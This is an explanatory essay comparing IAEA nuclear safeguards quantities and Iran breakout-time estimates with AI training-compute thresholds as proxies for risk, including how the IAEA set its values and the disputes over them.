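# Nuclear significant quantities, breakout times and AI compute thresholds

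## What the nuclear and AI numbers are meant to measure

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses it to plan inspections. Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon after deciding to do so. American officials used it to negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

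Since 2023, governments have included a similar kind of number, the compute threshold, in rules on artificial intelligence. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a legal duty, review or prohibition applies. Breakout time also has a possible AI counterpart, AI capability latency, which is the time an actor would need to get from the AI capabilities it now has, or is allowed, to a specified dangerous one.

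### Nuclear material, the treaty and the Iran deal

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) that matters for weapons. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning a uranium gas in centrifuges. Fuel for power reactors typically stays below 5% uranium-235, while weapons uranium contains about 90%; the IAEA classes uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so states make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and separating the plutonium from the spent fuel. Both routes require large, specialised plants, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), describes getting the material as a necessary but technically challenging step towards a bomb. The same centrifuges can make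 reactor fuel or weapons uranium, which complicates inspectors' work.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since 1970, divides its members into five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and all others. Under Article I, the five may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other members may not obtain or produce such weapons, and each must accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty does not limit how much uranium they may enrich for peaceful purposes. Any member may withdraw on three months' notice.

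The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States declare their material and plants. Inspectors then measure and sample the material, compare the records with what they find, and rely on seals and surveillance equipment between visits. Since undeclared activities came to light in some states in the 1990s, the agency has also put more effort into looking for what states leave out of their declarations. The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance.

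*IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983) gives practical reasons for building the system around material rather than scientists or blueprints. Most nuclear materials have physical characteristics that make them easy to detect and measure accurately, unlike poison gases or bacteria. In the early years, the materials were also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, so the agency could follow their production and movement fairly easily.

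The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, added limits that the NPT lacks. Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to restrict its enrichment and its heavy-water reactor programme and to accept extra monitoring, in return for sanctions relief. Under these limits, Iran would have needed at least one year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon at its declared plants, and this was to remain the case for at least ten years. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA found that Iran was exceeding the limits. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback" procedure, which restored UN sanctions the following month. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions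 Reimposition* (2026), the deal is effectively no longer in force.

### Training compute, and why regulators count it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation on numbers in the format that most AI training uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Developers often run tens of thousands of chips together to train a large model,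 and by 2024 the largest training runs had reached 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

Running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. A single request takes far less computation than training did, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the amount used in training. Developers can also improve a model's answers by spending more computation on each request. Rules based on training compute therefore leave out part of what determines a model's performance.

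Regulators count compute anyway, largely because developers have to book and budget for chips in advance and so can estimate the FLOP before the model exists. Evaluators can test what a model can do only once it exists, and they have no agreed way of running those tests. Outsiders can also check compute without seeing a developer's secrets, because cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. And since large training runs are expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small firms and universities.

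Compute thresholds make sense only if training compute is related to danger, and the case that it is rests on three correlations. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's "loss", the amount of error in its predictions. Lower loss has tended to go with greater ability at practical tasks, and a more able model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it malfunctions. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, but ability improves less evenly. Early versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The correlation between ability and harm is looser still, since harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler concluded in 2024 that compute was the best available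 first filter, while granting that all three correlations were imperfect.

### Proxies and their two errors

A proxy is something measurable used in place of something that matters but cannot be measured directly. Specialists in both fields use the word for these numbers. Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". The Congressional Research Service, in *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), describes the breakout timeline in the JCPOA talks as an "unclassified proxy measure" of Iran's weapons capabilities.

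Any threshold based on a proxy can cover harmless cases, which lawyers call over-inclusion, or miss dangerous ones, which they call under-inclusion. A compute threshold is over-inclusive if it covers a huge model with no worrying abilities, and under-inclusive if it misses a small, specialised model that has them. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed very little compute compared with leading language models, and some biological and chemical tools of similar size could help an attacker.

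The nuclear numbers have the same problem. The IAEA noted in its 1983 booklet that one missing significant quantity might have considerable political repercussions in one country and much less significance in another. The one-year breakout estimate for Iran covered only declared plants, although the US government had judged that Iran would more probably use secret ones. Such an estimate can be quite accurate for the plants it covers and still leave out the more likely route to a bomb.

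Proxy errors are different from measurement errors. Inspectors can weigh uranium wrongly and a developer can miscount its FLOP, and better instruments and common standards would help with both. A proxy error can remain even when the measurement is perfect. For example, a harmless model can exceed a compute threshold meant for dangerous ones even if its FLOP count is exactly right.

Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous cases but also more harmless ones, and raising it catches fewer of both. Only a proxy that tracks the danger more closely can reduce missed dangers and false alarms at once, and such proxies tend to be harder to measure. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude proxy should trigger light, provisional requirements, and that regulators should save burdensome, final ones for better evidence.

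### Three jobs for a threshold

How much a proxy error costs depends on what happens when someone crosses the line, and thresholds do at least three different jobs.

The mildest use of a threshold is to start scrutiny. Somebody has to look more closely at whatever crosses it, but crossing it proves nothing. The European Union's AI Act works mainly in this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, deal with the risks and report serious incidents. If the model proves harmless, the provider has lost time and money. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is worse, though the Commission can still individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk.

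A threshold can also help set how often to inspect. IAEA inspectors aim to notice that a significant quantity (25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, for example) has gone missing within a period called the timeliness goal. This period is shorter for material with a shorter conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long it would take to turn a given form of material into weapon components. For highly enriched uranium of the kind Iran holds, IAEA guidelines call for a check every month, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Compute thresholds have mostly not been used to set how often models are tested. Heim and Koessler suggest repeating capability tests periodically as developers improve a model, but they do not tie the interval to the amount of compute.

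The most demanding use of these numbers is to define what is forbidden. The JCPOA capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, at 3.67% enrichment. For AI, some proposals would forbid training above a very high level of compute, with narrow exceptions such as work by a multinational consortium. Both kinds of proxy error do more harm when the number sets a ban. A ban that covers harmless projects stops useful work outright, and people running a dangerous project just below the limit can point out that they have broken no rule.

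Inspectors use the significant quantity to set detection goals, but people easily mistake it for a legal limit or, worse, an allowance. The IAEA defines diversion as the removal of any amount of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons or for unknown purposes, so a state that diverts half a significant quantity has broken its agreement. Inspectors may also aim to detect smaller losses where they can. At a typical research reactor in the early 1980s, they counted fuel assemblies in order to notice the loss of a single one, which held far less than a significant quantity. Anyone who wants an AI treaty to borrow the idea has to decide whether its number will be a detection goal, a legal limit or an allowance.

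### Capability, intent and action

A threshold or a time estimate concerns only an actor's capability (what it could do), not its intent (what it means to do) or its actions (what it is doing). Arguments about Iran have often confused the three, though they are reasonably distinct in the published record.

In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed Iran's capability, judging that it would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. A public US intelligence assessment of the same year addressed Iran's actions and found that it was not building a nuclear weapon. It also found that the supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, which is evidence about intent. So is Iran's pledge in a June 2026 memorandum with the United States not to procure or develop nuclear weapons, though how far to believe the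 pledge is a separate question. These statements can all be true at once. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also distinguished capability from action when he told the Associated Press that Iran's stockpile could allow as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to weaponise, but that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

When the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could acquire weapons material, its definition of the analysis excludes judgements about whether the state intends to follow any of them. Inspectors plan their work around what the state is capable of doing and look for evidence that it has acted.

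Even capability becomes hard to judge when inspectors can no longer count a country's nuclear material. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and that its highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. People still cite the last verified figure for the stockpile, but nobody outside Iran can now check where the material is or how quickly Iran could use it.

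Training compute also relates only to capability. A FLOP count doesn't show what the developer wants the model for or what its users will do with it. Researchers once had MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, which changed its purpose but not the amount of compute that had gone into training it.

### The two comparisons

The significant quantity and the compute threshold are both amounts of an input that someone can count, and each stands in for an ability to do great harm. A significant quantity refers to one nuclear explosive device, with an allowance for material lost in manufacture, and physics ties the amount to the device at least loosely. By contrast, a given number of FLOP corresponds to no particular weapon or harmful act, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute. The comparison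 therefore depends on whether a count of operations can be tied to a danger firmly enough, and for long enough, to serve the purpose that a law or treaty gives it.

Breakout time and AI capability latency are both durations, so each needs a defined start and end. Breakout time runs from a state's decision to break out until it has enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, though building a working bomb takes longer. Defining AI capability latency requires specifying the starting capabilities, the actor and its resources, and, most importantly, the dangerous capability that marks the end.

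Both estimates matter because they affect the response window, the time between detecting a violation and the point at which action comes too late. A breakout time of one year gives other governments a year to respond only if they learn of the decision to build a weapon on the day it is made. Each week that passes before detection shortens the window by a week, and the same would be true for any AI estimate.

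## How the IAEA set its significant quantities, and why they are disputed

Governments have time to respond to missing nuclear material only if inspectors notice the loss soon enough. The IAEA therefore had to decide how large a loss its inspectors should detect, how quickly, and with what certainty. It chose its figures in the 1970s and called them provisional, but the plutonium and uranium quantities are still the same today. Critics have argued for decades that these quantities are too large, yet inspectors have not always been able to meet even the existing goals.

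### Four terms that needed numbers

When the NPT entered into force in 1970, the IAEA needed a standard agreement under which non-nuclear-weapon states would accept inspection. Its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, approved the contents that year. The text is known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 states that the technical objective of safeguards is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence "by the risk of early detection", but it gives no figures. The agency's older safeguards system, from the 1960s, had no explicit technical objective, and inspectors had developed their approach through practice.

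The IAEA explained in its 1983 booklet that it needed numbers for four terms to plan inspections and judge them afterwards. The significant quantity is the amount of material whose loss inspectors should notice, and the detection time is how soon they should notice it. The detection probability is the chance that they will notice it, and the false alarm probability is the chance that they will wrongly conclude that a state has broken its agreement. These numbers, together with the accuracy of the instruments, determine how many samples inspectors have to take, so planners cannot choose each number independently.

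The IAEA adopted its quantities from a United Nations report of October 1967 on the effects of nuclear weapons, which estimated the "threshold amount" of material needed for a single explosive device. For the times, it relied on a technical panel, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI). According to Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, Director General Sigvard Eklund set up the group in 1975, and one of its first tasks was to advise on how effectively the agency was carrying out safeguards. The first annual implementation report, which Eklund submitted to the Board in 1977, stated that no significant quantity had been diverted in any of the 40 states the agency inspected in 1976. The next report, covering 1977, gave the Board the detection goals that the agency was still using in 1983.

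The IAEA wrote that the parameters behind these goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", and that policy had to play a part in choosing them. Physics determines how little material can sustain a chain reaction, but planners have to judge how skilled a bomb-maker to assume, whether a 90% chance of detection is good enough, and how often a plant should have to stop work for an inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, similarly concluded that any safeguards system involves some subjectivity, and that inspectors may be able to prove a violation but can never definitively establish compliance.

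### What a significant quantity is

The IAEA's current glossary (2022) sets a cautious test for a significant quantity. An amount meets the test if nobody can rule out building a device with it, even if nobody has shown that a particular state could do so.

The values depend on how much more work the material needs. Direct-use material is material that a state could use in a device without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor. For this category, the significant quantities are:

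- 8 kilograms of plutonium
- 8 kilograms of uranium-233, an isotope that reactors produce from thorium
- 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium

Indirect-use material needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon, so the amounts are larger, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%, or 20 tonnes of thorium. For uranium, the agency counts only the uranium-235, so the material always weighs more than the stated amount. For example, it takes about 10 tonnes of natural uranium to contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

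For direct-use material, the IAEA kept the weights in the UN estimates but applied them to a wider range of materials. The UN figures referred to nearly pure plutonium-239 and to uranium containing more than 90% uranium-235. The IAEA's plutonium value covers almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes, and its value for highly enriched uranium applies from 20% upwards. Each value therefore covers materials that would not be equally useful to a weapons programme. This simplifies the accounting, but it is also one of the things critics object to.

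People often misunderstand the significant quantity. It is larger than a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, because it includes an allowance for material lost during processing and manufacture. The 1983 booklet acknowledged that states with nuclear weapons had techniques for managing with less than the significant quantity, but treated these as special cases that it did not need to consider. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) objects to descriptions of the number as either a minimum or the approximate amount for one bomb. The number is not a legal limit either. The glossary has no legal status, and the IAEA says that nobody should use it to settle disputes over what a safeguards agreement means.

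The agency also chose the number with governments in mind, rather than thieves. A national authority guarding a plutonium store against terrorists may treat a much smaller loss as significant, because plutonium is highly toxic. International inspectors mainly look for states that want an explosive device, which requires a relatively large amount. Analysts outside the agency have used the significant quantity as the end point for breakout estimates, although the IAEA did not design it for that purpose.

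### Conversion times and the inspection calendar

The IAEA started from conversion times to decide how soon inspectors should notice a loss. These estimates assume that the state already has conversion plants, has tested its processes and has the non-nuclear parts of the device ready. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. A conversion time therefore covers only one step, under assumptions that favour the state, and is not an estimate of how long a real weapons programme would take.

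The current estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks for their compounds and for scrap, and one to three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel. Low-enriched and natural uranium would take three to twelve months. The 1983 booklet gave about one year for this last group, so the agency has since allowed for a state working faster, but it has not changed the corresponding significant quantity.

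SAGSI advised that the detection time should be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, and the IAEA interpreted this as a factor of one to three. Inspectors are meant to check often enough to discover a loss before the state has finished converting the material, or soon afterwards. In 1983 the inspection goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium was two to three weeks, longer than the seven to ten days allowed for converting metal. "Timely" detection could therefore come after conversion was complete, although the state would still have to assemble the device.

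Even these intervals were difficult to keep at plants that process nuclear material in bulk. For a full physical inventory, operators usually have to stop the process, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert everything inside into a form that inspectors can measure accurately. This often takes more than seven to ten days, so if inspectors had relied on full inventories alone to meet the shortest detection time, the plant would have had no time for production. The IAEA estimated that four shutdowns a year was the practical maximum, and most operators were reluctant to accept more than one or two.

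The agency settled for at least one full inventory a year, which was enough for low-enriched and natural uranium, and used other methods for the rest. Inspectors sealed material that was not in use, and they filmed spent-fuel ponds and reviewed the footage every two to three months. Where plutonium or highly enriched uranium was moving through a plant, they took frequent partial inventories, and at some larger plants they were present continuously.

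Short detection times are mainly a defence against abrupt diversion, the removal of a large amount at once. The IAEA thought this less likely than protracted diversion, the removal of many small amounts over a long period. A state that took several significant quantities at once would know that the next inventory would reveal the loss, and it could instead leave the NPT legally on three months' notice. But the agency also expected more countries to become technically able to attempt abrupt diversion with the spread of enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from spent fuel). How well inspectors can detect protracted diversion depends on the period chosen. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that however small a loss inspectors can detect in a year, a state might remove the same amount over a longer time, though the office still saw some value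 in slowing the state down.

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA turned these goals into the Safeguards Criteria, rules for which checks inspectors should make at each type of facility, and how often. Each facility had a quantity goal and a timeliness goal. To meet the quantity goal, inspectors had to do enough to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, usually about a year. To meet the timeliness goal, they had to make enough periodic checks to conclude that there had been no abrupt diversion during the calendar year. The IAEA assumed it could never rule out that a state was able to convert diverted material for a weapon, whatever else it knew about that state. Similar plants holding similar material would therefore get similar inspections, whether or not anyone suspected their governments of wanting a bomb.

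### How certain inspectors try to be

Inspectors rarely measure everything in a plant. They pick items at random and take enough samples to have a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss they are looking for. They also aim to keep the probability of a false alarm below 5%. False alarms happen because every measurement has some error, which can make a complete inventory appear short. A more sensitive alarm would detect more real losses but also raise more false alarms against honest operators.

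Roberts (2012) argued in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* that if nuclear power spread and inspections multiplied, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce more false accusations than governments would tolerate. The agency, he argued, would then have to choose between annoying its members and letting more material go unaccounted for. The trade-off is real, but Roberts probably overstates its size. According to the 1983 booklet, inspectors use the 5% figure only to calculate sample sizes. They investigate further when a sample looks wrong, which brings the actual rate of false alarms far below 5%.

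The probabilities also cover only part of the system. The agency can calculate the chance that its material accounting will reveal a loss. But in 1983 it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much cameras and seals add, so it had no overall detection probability for a plant that used them alongside accounting. The Office of Technology Assessment reasonably concluded that anyone who judges safeguards by measurement accuracy alone will underestimate them, though it is hard to tell by how much. Deterrence is even harder to quantify, because the IAEA cannot know how a government perceives the risk of getting caught, or what penalties other states would impose if it were.

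### Where practice departs from the goal

Counting works well when the material comes in discrete items. At a typical light-water reactor, inspectors check whether even one fuel assembly is missing, and an assembly normally contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases there is nothing to count, so inspectors have to weigh and sample the material, including scrap and waste.

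Setting a smaller significant quantity would not make such measurements more accurate. In 1983 their uncertainty was generally about 1% of the material measured. This hardly matters at a small plant, but at a large one 1% of the material can exceed a significant quantity, sometimes by a wide margin. The plant's records may then differ from its measured stock by more than a significant quantity even though nothing is missing, and a real loss of the same size could be mistaken for measurement error.

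The IAEA responded by relaxing the goal where it could not meet it. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, it aimed to detect the loss of up to five significant quantities rather than one. It acknowledged that inspectors at such a plant might not detect the diversion of one significant quantity with the desired level of confidence. It accepted this because the material would still need further enrichment, or irradiation in a reactor, before it could be used in a weapon, and each additional step would give inspectors another chance to notice. Inspectors can still detect losses smaller than five significant quantities, but they are less likely to.

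The quantity goal has another gap because inspectors apply it plant by plant. In a country with a large nuclear industry, small losses at many plants could in theory add up to a significant quantity even if no single plant exceeded its own goal. The IAEA considered this route unattractive because it would require the cooperation of many installations and their staff and carry a high risk of exposure. Guarding against it fully would have required something like the security that a state applies to its own plants, which governments would not have accepted from an international body. The IAEA conceded that the overall situation was "obviously not entirely satisfactory".

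Large reprocessing plants troubled outside analysts more, because they separate plutonium, which needs no further enrichment. In 1983 no large plant handling direct-use material in bulk was under safeguards, and most were in nuclear-weapon states. By 1995 Japan was building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho-mura that would be under safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that conventional accounting could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant processing much more than about 100 tons of spent fuel annually. The IAEA hoped to do better by taking very frequent inventories while the process was running, but it had not proved the method on that scale. The office also judged that the IAEA had not shown it could safeguard such a plant to its usual standard, or considered that it might be unable to.

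A lack of money also limited the inspections. In 1981 the agency carried out only about 54% of the routine inspection effort it had agreed with states, up from 39% in 1979. From 1985, governments allowed its safeguards budget almost no real growth. According to Roberts, the number of significant quantities under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of days inspectors worked stayed roughly constant.

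The most detailed published figures suggest that inspectors usually met their goals. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) gives results from the agency's confidential implementation report for 2000. Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, counts 276 facilities with direct-use material. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of them and the timeliness goal at 85%. They did less well at the more sensitive plants, meeting the quantity goal at six of nine enrichment plants and three of four reprocessing plants. A missed goal means that inspectors did not complete the checks needed to support their conclusion in the usual way, not that material is missing. Roberts, by contrast, writes that inspectors rarely met the timeliness goals, though he also complains that performance data are hard to find.

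Roberts also looked at Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, the four best-known cases of illicit nuclear activity at the time. The agency appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in all four, although the detailed evaluations are not public. But its inspectors uncovered the violation only in North Korea, with help from American satellite images. The goals concerned declared material, and much of the illicit activity took place elsewhere.

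### The argument over lowering the values

The argument for smaller quantities is based on weapons physics. In the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called on the IAEA to cut its plutonium and highly enriched uranium values about eightfold. It was especially concerned about a future in which countries would rely on safeguards rather than arsenals for their security. Other analysts did not call for so large a cut but agreed that the values should be lower. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many considered the thresholds probably too high even for a state making its first device. It thought the US Department of Energy had all but confirmed this by publishing a lower figure for plutonium.

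Moore attributes the difference between the department's figure and the IAEA's to assumptions about the adversary, so the department's figure does not show that the IAEA made an arithmetical mistake. Assuming a highly capable designer gives a smaller number than assuming a state building its first device with limited experience. The IAEA made the second assumption when it set aside the techniques available to nuclear-weapon states. That assumption was easier to defend in 1967 than it is now, since knowledge and computing have spread, but no calculation can determine which adversary to plan for.

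Moore was replying to an article by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (November 2025). Lyman was concerned with uranium enriched to just under 20%, which some new reactor designs would use as fuel. Below 20%, the significant quantity triples from 25 to 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and the estimated conversion time rises from days or weeks to months, although the material itself changes very little. Lyman noted that these values date from the agency's first glossary, in 1980, and remain the basis of its inspection goals. Moore did not dispute Lyman's concern and objected only to the loose description of a significant quantity as roughly enough for one early-style weapon.

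Another possible reform is to adjust the significant quantities material by material instead of cutting them all. Moore cites an article by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko (2016) in *The Nonproliferation Review*, which compared the values for different materials and the categories that national regulators use, and concluded that the present system may regulate some materials too lightly and others too strictly. On this view, the IAEA should tighten control of some materials and could save money on others. This proposal fits the history of the numbers better than a uniform cut, because the IAEA applied a few estimates for nearly pure material to a much wider range of materials.

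Those who defend the existing values mainly argue about the cost and effect of changing them, and seldom claim that a state would need that much material. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. This would be a huge expense for an agency he describes as chronically underfunded, which is why he considers any change politically charged.

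His doubling is best taken as a rule of thumb, because the extra work would not fall evenly. The agency sets its shortest inspection intervals mainly by conversion time, which a smaller quantity would not change. The Office of Technology Assessment said that inspectors would have to visit several small facilities more often, in states that do not yet possess one significant quantity under the present definition. It said they would also find it even harder to meet the goal at large bulk plants, where they already had difficulty. Lower values would thus improve safeguards at small sites, but at the largest plants they might mostly produce a stricter goal that inspectors could not meet.

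Money spent on detecting smaller losses also can't be spent on finding secret sites. The same study judged that making sure states have no undeclared facilities probably matters more than gradual improvements at declared ones, but that diversion from declared plants would become attractive again if safeguards there deteriorated far enough. Moore similarly writes that if a state could divert enough for a weapon without crossing the current values, there is an arguable "hole" in the system, and that governments should acknowledge it, keep reviewing it and change the values if the risk becomes too great. The critics have the stronger technical argument, and the main obstacle to acting on it is that member states would have to pay for the changes.

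### Judging the state as a whole

The IAEA has changed how it uses the quantities more than it has changed the quantities themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. In 1992 they found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. Until then the agency had mainly checked whether declared material was where the state said it was. Afterwards it also tried to establish whether states' declarations were complete. The Board affirmed in February 1992 that INFCIRC/153 already covered undeclared material. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it.

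This work led to the state-level concept, a term the agency first used in its report for 2004. Under this concept, the IAEA considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities together, rather than adding up separate judgements about individual plants. Analysts map the technically plausible routes by which the state could acquire weapons material, decide which steps inspectors most need to be able to detect, and plan each year's checks. They also consider six "state-specific factors", including the country's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting system and how well it cooperates with inspectors.

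This approach still uses the significant quantity. By definition, each route ends when the state has one significant quantity of suitable material in metal form, and a plan may still specify how likely inspectors should be to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. But the agency no longer has to follow the same routine everywhere. If it has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can reduce some of the checks at that country's declared plants.

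Efficiency was part of the appeal. The old rules based inspections on the amount of nuclear material, so much of the effort went to Japan, Germany and Canada, which had large civilian industries, rather than to the countries that caused the most concern. The agency could not simply redirect its inspectors to suspicious states, because its statute forbids it to discriminate among members. Having analysts assess the same factors in the same way for every country offered a means of redirecting inspections without discriminating.

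Some governments suspected that the concept would lead to discrimination. Mayhew traces the dispute to a Board meeting in June 2012, when several states began to question the concept. Russia accused the agency's staff of making decisions about safeguards "behind closed doors". Others feared that politics, or intelligence from rival governments, would influence the agency's conclusions. The Board had found Syria in breach of its obligations a year earlier, largely on the basis of American intelligence, and the IAEA had for a time described its new approach as "information-driven". Some states also feared that the agency might use the concept to exercise the powers of the Additional Protocol in countries that had never accepted it.

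A first explanatory report in 2013 made matters worse, partly because senior officials contradicted one another about what the terms meant. The agency then spent a year answering member states' questions and produced a much longer document in 2014. It stated that the concept created no new rights or obligations, that the list of six factors was complete, and that analysts would assess them objectively from factual information. According to Mayhew, the agency checks the credibility of third-party information and still bases its conclusions mainly on states' own accounts and its inspectors' findings. Some vocal critics received the 2014 document well, but the debate was still going on when Mayhew wrote in 2020. By the end of 2019 the agency had prepared individual approaches for 131 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded material, measured in significant quantities, in countries with comprehensive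 safeguards agreements.

Other critics have worried that the agency would neglect material accounting. In 2004 SAGSI found the Safeguards Criteria "basically sound" but wanted the agency to apply its newer, integrated methods more widely. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, a paper for the American non-proliferation group NPEC, warned against doing so at the expense of material accounting at declared plants. In 2012 Roberts thought the state-level criteria were still rudimentary and saw a risk that they would make verification more political.

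The change has also made the agency's performance harder to check. Under the old rules, member states could read how often inspectors had met the quantity and timeliness goals at each type of plant, and why they had missed any. Heinonen found that the report for 2010 gave much less of this information and the report for 2015 gave none, though the agency's internal guidelines still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for plants and states. He wanted the IAEA to report the results to its members again, so they could see how its annual conclusions related to what inspectors had verified.

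## What a breakout-time estimate includes and leaves out

Officials and analysts outside the IAEA also use the significant quantity to estimate breakout times. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, Arms Control Association, 2020) notes that every country has a breakout time in principle. The best-known estimates are for Iran.

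### What the estimate counts

Breakout time runs from a government's decision to break out until it has enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The uranium is still a gas then, and the state may not have built the rest of the weapon. Analysts usually assume that the state acts openly, expelling or ignoring inspectors and running the plants the inspectors already know about as fast as it can. A weapon can also use plutonium, but Iran had no plant for separating it from spent fuel, so the estimates for Iran concern uranium.

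A breakout-time estimate depends on how much enriched uranium the state has, how far it is enriched, and the number and type of centrifuges and how they are connected. Analysts also have to assume how much material one weapon requires, and they normally use the significant quantity. Finally, they have to assume how quickly operators could rearrange the centrifuges, how many would break, and how much uranium would be wasted.

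When inspectors have access, they can report the stock and the number of machines fairly exactly, but efficiency is harder to determine. More than a decade of IAEA reports covers the performance of the IR-1, Iran's oldest centrifuge, and the United States reportedly runs a set of IR-1s to test its assumptions. Iran's newer models have no such public record. The International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, objected in *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) that breakout time is estimated rather than measured, and that experts with the same data reach different answers, even among the governments then negotiating with Iran. That is true, though it is a reason to publish the assumptions along with the number, which officials have seldom done in detail.

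### The official figures for Iran

In April 2015, the White House fact sheet *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The framework it described, which preceded the final nuclear deal, was to raise that to at least one year for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all IR-1s, and use only 5,060 of them for enrichment. It would also reduce its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. With fewer centrifuges and less uranium to start from, Iran would need longer to break out. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, still gave a similar assessment in January 2019, when Iran was keeping to the limits.

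The figure of two to three months is less precise than it looks. The Arms Control Association gives the same range for the period before a 2013 interim agreement. Under that agreement, Iran diluted or converted its uranium enriched to 20%, which the association says lengthened the breakout time. Yet the White House was still using two to three months in 2015. The published figures don't show why. The range may have been too broad to reflect the change, or officials may have revised another assumption in the meantime.

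The estimates fell after Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by June 2020 they ranged from three to six months. In March 2022 a State Department official gave a figure of as little as one week. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Antony J. Blinken* (2024) that "one or two weeks" was probably the realistic figure, and that Iran had not produced a weapon. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was "probably less than one week." These last three figures do not establish a trend, since the 2022 figure was a minimum and Blinken's was his idea of a realistic case, which makes the two compatible.

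Breakout time fell from a year to a week mostly because Iran had accumulated uranium enriched to 60%. Most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages, so this uranium needs relatively little further work to reach weapons grade. Iran had also installed more centrifuges than the deal allowed, some of them newer models, at more sites.

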